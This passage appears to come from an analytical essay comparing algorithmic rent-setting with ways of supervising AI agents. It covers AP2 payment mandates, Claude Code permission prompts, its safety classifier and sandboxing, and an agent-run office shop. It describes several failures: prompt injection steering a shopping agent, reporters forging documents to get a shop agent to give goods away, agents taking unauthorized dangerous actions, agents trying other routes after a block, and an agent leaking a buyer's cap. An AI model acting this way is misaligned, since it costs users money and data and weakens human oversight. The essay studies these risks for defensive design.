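Suppose two landlords would each have charged $2,000 for a one-bedroom. They agree to take their starting rents from the same program, which recommends $2,200, and each then cuts that figure by 5%. Neither accepts the recommendation, but both charge $2,090. The government argues that their freedom to cut the price is no defense, because the agreement on starting rents still raised what tenants pay. If each landlord had licensed the program independently and no confidential data had passed between them, the situation would look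 much more like the hotel case, even with the same rents.

A seller's right to refuse a recommended price matters when a court is deciding whether a software license by itself restricts the seller's prices. It matters much less if competitors have agreed to start from the same numbers. Similarly, a landlord who set her own 3% limit in the software can cite it as evidence that the license didn't bind her, but the limit wouldn't excuse an agreement with a competing landlord.

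Renters who brought their own lawsuits over RealPage's software have reached settlements of about $360 million. In California, a law in force since January 2026 makes it illegal in itself to coerce anyone into adopting a price recommended by an algorithm that competitors share.

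## What carries over to AI agents

Pricing software only changes prices. An AI agent, a language model that acts through tools, can take many kinds of action. It might search the web, edit files, send messages or pay for goods, and it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

People supervise agents in the same two ways. A spending cap, a list of permitted sellers and an expiry date are limits, because the agent can act freely within them. A *permission prompt* is a form of approval, because it pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses its next action. Shopping agents are the closest match to pricing software, because the main thing to control in both is an amount of money.

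### One purchase, authorized two ways

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for proving to a seller and a payment company that a person authorized an agent's purchase. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

In AP2, a *mandate* is a digitally signed record of permission. The launch version had "intent" and "cart" mandates. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for what it pays. An open mandate states conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't arranged yet, while a closed mandate covers one exact cart.

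AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, for $199. If the buyer wants to approve the exact cart, which AP2 calls "Human Present", the agent fills the cart and the merchant signs a checkout listing the sneakers, the price, and the shipping and return terms. The agent passes this to a *Trusted Surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model. The buyer reads the details there and confirms with, say, her fingerprint, which closes both mandates. The company that holds her card details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token. The merchant checks that the cart hasn't changed and takes the payment.

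In the "Human Not Present" version, which AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out, she decides before the agent shops. The agent drafts two open mandates with her conditions: one pair of these sneakers, from this merchant, for at most $200, within an hour. She approves them on the Trusted Surface and leaves. Once the agent has filled the cart, it closes the mandates with its own digital key. The merchant then checks the item and the seller against her conditions, and her card company checks the amount.

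The table shows how five situations at checkout would turn out.

| At checkout | Human Present | Human Not Present |
|---|---|---|
| The sneakers cost $199 | She decides | The purchase goes through |
| The price has risen to $210 | She decides | It fails, because $210 is above the cap |
| The cart contains the wrong size | She has to notice | It fails, because that item isn't on her list |
| Another shop charges $150 | She has to find out | It goes through at $199 |
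| The merchant has stopped taking returns | She has to notice | It goes through |

The limits catch the wrong size more reliably than a hurried buyer would. But they miss the change in the return policy, because AP2's standard checkout conditions cover only the merchant and the items. Companies can define more conditions, though someone would have to think of returns in advance.

AP2 also allows exception review. If the merchant can't tell whether a cart meets the buyer's conditions, it can send back an error to request her approval of the exact cart.

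A buyer who sets limits still has to approve them, because the agent writes the conditions and she signs them. If she asks for sneakers "for about $200" and the agent drafts a cap of $250, she has to notice the difference. She is much like a landlord whose software comes with the 3% already filled in, although she sees the number at least once.

The cap also has to mean the same thing to everyone who checks it. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the cap in whole cents, so 20000 means $200. But its short example of a cap is 100.50, which looks like dollars. A card company that followed the example would read the buyer's $200 cap as $20,000.

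### From one purchase to many

A cap on each purchase doesn't limit the total, just as a daily change limit doesn't stop small increases from compounding. AP2 lets a buyer authorize repeat purchases, so an agent allowed to spend up to $200 a month for 12 months can spend $2,400. A total budget of $1,000 would stop it after five $199 purchases.

However, the budget and the maximum number of purchases are both optional. A buyer who permits purchases "on demand" and sets neither has limited the amount of each purchase but not the total. Only an expiry date would then stop the spending. It is also optional, though AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task.

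Total spending can also grow when the user adds suppliers. Suppose an agent can pay each of three suppliers up to $500 a week, or $1,500 in all. Adding a fourth raises the total to $2,000, even though the limit for each supplier stays the same. Dakota, a payments company, therefore requires a ceiling on total spending or on the number of payments before a customer can add a payee.

Caps matter more for agents than for pricing software because strangers can manipulate an agent. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that developers can't prevent such attacks, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the buyer's conditions to limit the damage. If the buyer allows any running shoes under $200, a malicious page might steer the agent to a $199 pair worth $60. The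 purchase would pass every check, and the buyer would lose $139.

### How people answer permission prompts

The best data on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before most commands unless the user had chosen otherwise. Anthropic measured its own product in nearly all the studies below and published much of the data to support changes it was making to that product.

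Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither rate proves that people had stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99 of every 100 were safe.

Anthropic therefore planted errors, which nobody seems to have done with pricing software. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its *classifier*, a separate model that judges whether an action is safe. The classifier blocked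 937, or 89%.

From the published totals we can work out how often the two agreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person reviewing everything the classifier allowed would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. The combined detection rate would have been 89.6%, barely better than the classifier's own. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been unusually hard for people to catch too.

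Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits Anthropic's earlier argument that people pay less attention to each approval as the number of approvals grows. The drop could also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who click through everything get there sooner.

The testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. A programmer whose own files were at risk might check more carefully. Still, the hotel managers described earlier were setting real prices, and they too usually copied the software's figure after a large change.

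People examine some requests more closely, such as plans for a whole task, which Claude Code users reject 39% of the time. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to judge against what the user wanted. But a user who rejects a plan may only want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

### Users who widen their own limits

Many users wrote rules to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Many of these rules were very broad. One common type allows any Python program to run. Such a program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so the rule permits almost anything even though it looks like a limit.

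Others worked without limits. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. RealPage's advisors allegedly had to persuade landlords to widen auto-accept, whereas Claude Code's users loosened their checks on their own because each prompt interrupted their work.

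Experience changes how people supervise an agent. In an Anthropic study that The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also approved more actions automatically. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic attributes these differences to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

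This may be better supervision, but the figures don't establish that, because they measure interruptions per turn and a turn can contain many actions. If, hypothetically, new users' turns average 10 actions and experienced users' average 20, new users interrupt once every 200 actions and experienced users once every 222. Experienced users would then intervene slightly less per action, despite their higher rate per turn.

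Pricing has no close equivalent to interrupting an agent, because a manager can't stop a price change halfway. A programmer can stop an agent after it has edited two of the ten files it meant to change, but this works only if she is watching and the first two edits are harmless or easy to undo.

### Replacing the prompts

Anthropic has tried two ways to reduce permission prompts. The first is a *sandbox*, which restricts the files an agent can change and the websites it can reach. Anthropic describes it as setting boundaries in advance instead of asking about each command. The user is notified only when a command would cross a boundary, so this is exception review applied to files and websites instead of prices.

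In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal testing. At that rate, a session with 60 prompts would have about ten. If attention fades with repetition, the user would look at those ten more carefully. However, the 84% figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through.

In the second method, auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those in the user's project without approval, and the classifier approves or blocks nearly everything else. The classifier receives the user's requests and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When it blocks a command, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

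The classifier did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had tried to take dangerous actions the user hadn't authorized, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

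Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. This is compatible with the tester study, which compared the classifier with typical reviewers. Even an 89% detection rate leaves a large risk over time. If an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in a year and the classifier has an independent 89% chance of catching each one, there is a 69% chance that at least one gets through.

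Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall.

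A test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, provides little evidence about the classifier because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. In auto mode, none of the 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. With permission checks off and no extra safeguards, the success rate was 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A user who has never chosen a mode now gets the classifier and Anthropic's list of more than 20 categories of forbidden action. She can edit the list or return to manual prompts, much as a landlord could change RealPage's presets. Auto mode also ignores the broadest permission rules that users wrote for themselves, such as permission to run any Python program. The new default therefore removes many approvals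 and tightens some limits.

Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic presents this as a benefit, which it is for long, safe tasks, but a user who looks only when Claude stops has nine times as much work to check each time.

### Agents that run shops

Anthropic has also worked with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, to test agents that set prices. In *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves.

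The agent's instructions included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero and a rule against ordering far more than the shop could hold. Neither limit concerned the profit on a sale, and the shop lost money without breaking either one. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let employees talk it into discounts, and didn't take a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online.

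A price floor based on each item's cost, like the ones online sellers use, would have prevented the sales below cost. It wouldn't have stopped the agent from telling customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, because that error didn't involve the price.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models did much better. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, whose duties included deciding on requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive granted about eight such requests for every one it refused, an approval rate of about 89%, which is not far below that of Claude Code's users. An AI reviewer can be too lenient even though it doesn't get tired, particularly if it is a similar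 model to the agent it reviews and has similar weaknesses.

Reporters at The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in their newsroom and persuaded the agent to cut its prices to zero. After Andon Labs added the chief executive, the reporters forged board documents suspending the chief executive's authority, and the goods became free again. The shop lost more than $1,000. If ordinary code in the checkout system had enforced a minimum price, the agent couldn't have given anything away, even if it had accepted the forged documents as real.

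### Where an action differs from a price

A ceiling works on prices because they run from low to high, but an agent's actions have no such order. When Claude uploads code, the same command can be routine if the code goes to the team's private storage and cause a serious leak if it goes to a public site. The classifier now checks the destination, but a user writing her own limits would have to know that the destination is what matters.

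A limit on one kind of harm also doesn't prevent other kinds. An agent with a $200 spending cap can email a company's customer list to a stranger without spending anything. The agent can also leak the cap itself. AP2 puts the cap in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, so the merchant doesn't normally see it. But the shopping agent knows the cap and might mention it while negotiating. A merchant who would have accepted $150 could then charge $199, and the purchase would still meet every condition the buyer had set.

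Users can add limits on files, websites and recipients, but an agent can still use what they permit in ways they didn't expect. Anthropic found failures of this kind in its own products and revised the designs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). Suppose a programmer approves a code-sharing site so that an agent can download software. If the site also accepts uploads, the agent can publish her files there.

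Agents also respond to limits differently. Pricing software that reaches its ceiling stays there, whereas an agent that can't do something one way tries another. Auto mode depends on this, because Claude is supposed to find a safer way. But the next way it tries may be one that nobody thought to restrict. Delegation theory's warnings about employees who plan around a veto may therefore apply better to agents than to pricing software.

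An AI agent's mistakes can also be harder to reverse than a pricing mistake. A manager can lower a rent the next morning, although any lease signed in the meantime stands. An agent may send a message that nobody can take back, or permanently delete a database. This strengthens the case for asking a person to approve a few irreversible actions, even if she reviews routine ones badly. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

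Finally, a limit works only if something outside the model enforces it. In pricing software, a ceiling is usually a line of ordinary code that runs after the model. For an agent, the limit may be only a sentence in the instructions, which leaves the model to decide whether an action complies. In 2026, developers including Anthropic reported that agents had done things their users had not authorized. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points companies that deploy agents toward controls in the surrounding system, which behave the same way every time. AP2 likewise requires ordinary code to check every mandate, even when the merchant or card company uses its own agent.

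AP2 still doesn't ensure that an agent buys only once. An agent isn't supposed to make a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has received a rejection of the first or the buyer has authorized repeats. But the specification makes the shopping agent responsible for following that rule, and the agent is the least trusted participant in the protocol. Card companies and payment processors "may" reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. If none of them does, an agent with a $200 cap could buy two pairs of the sneakers for $398.
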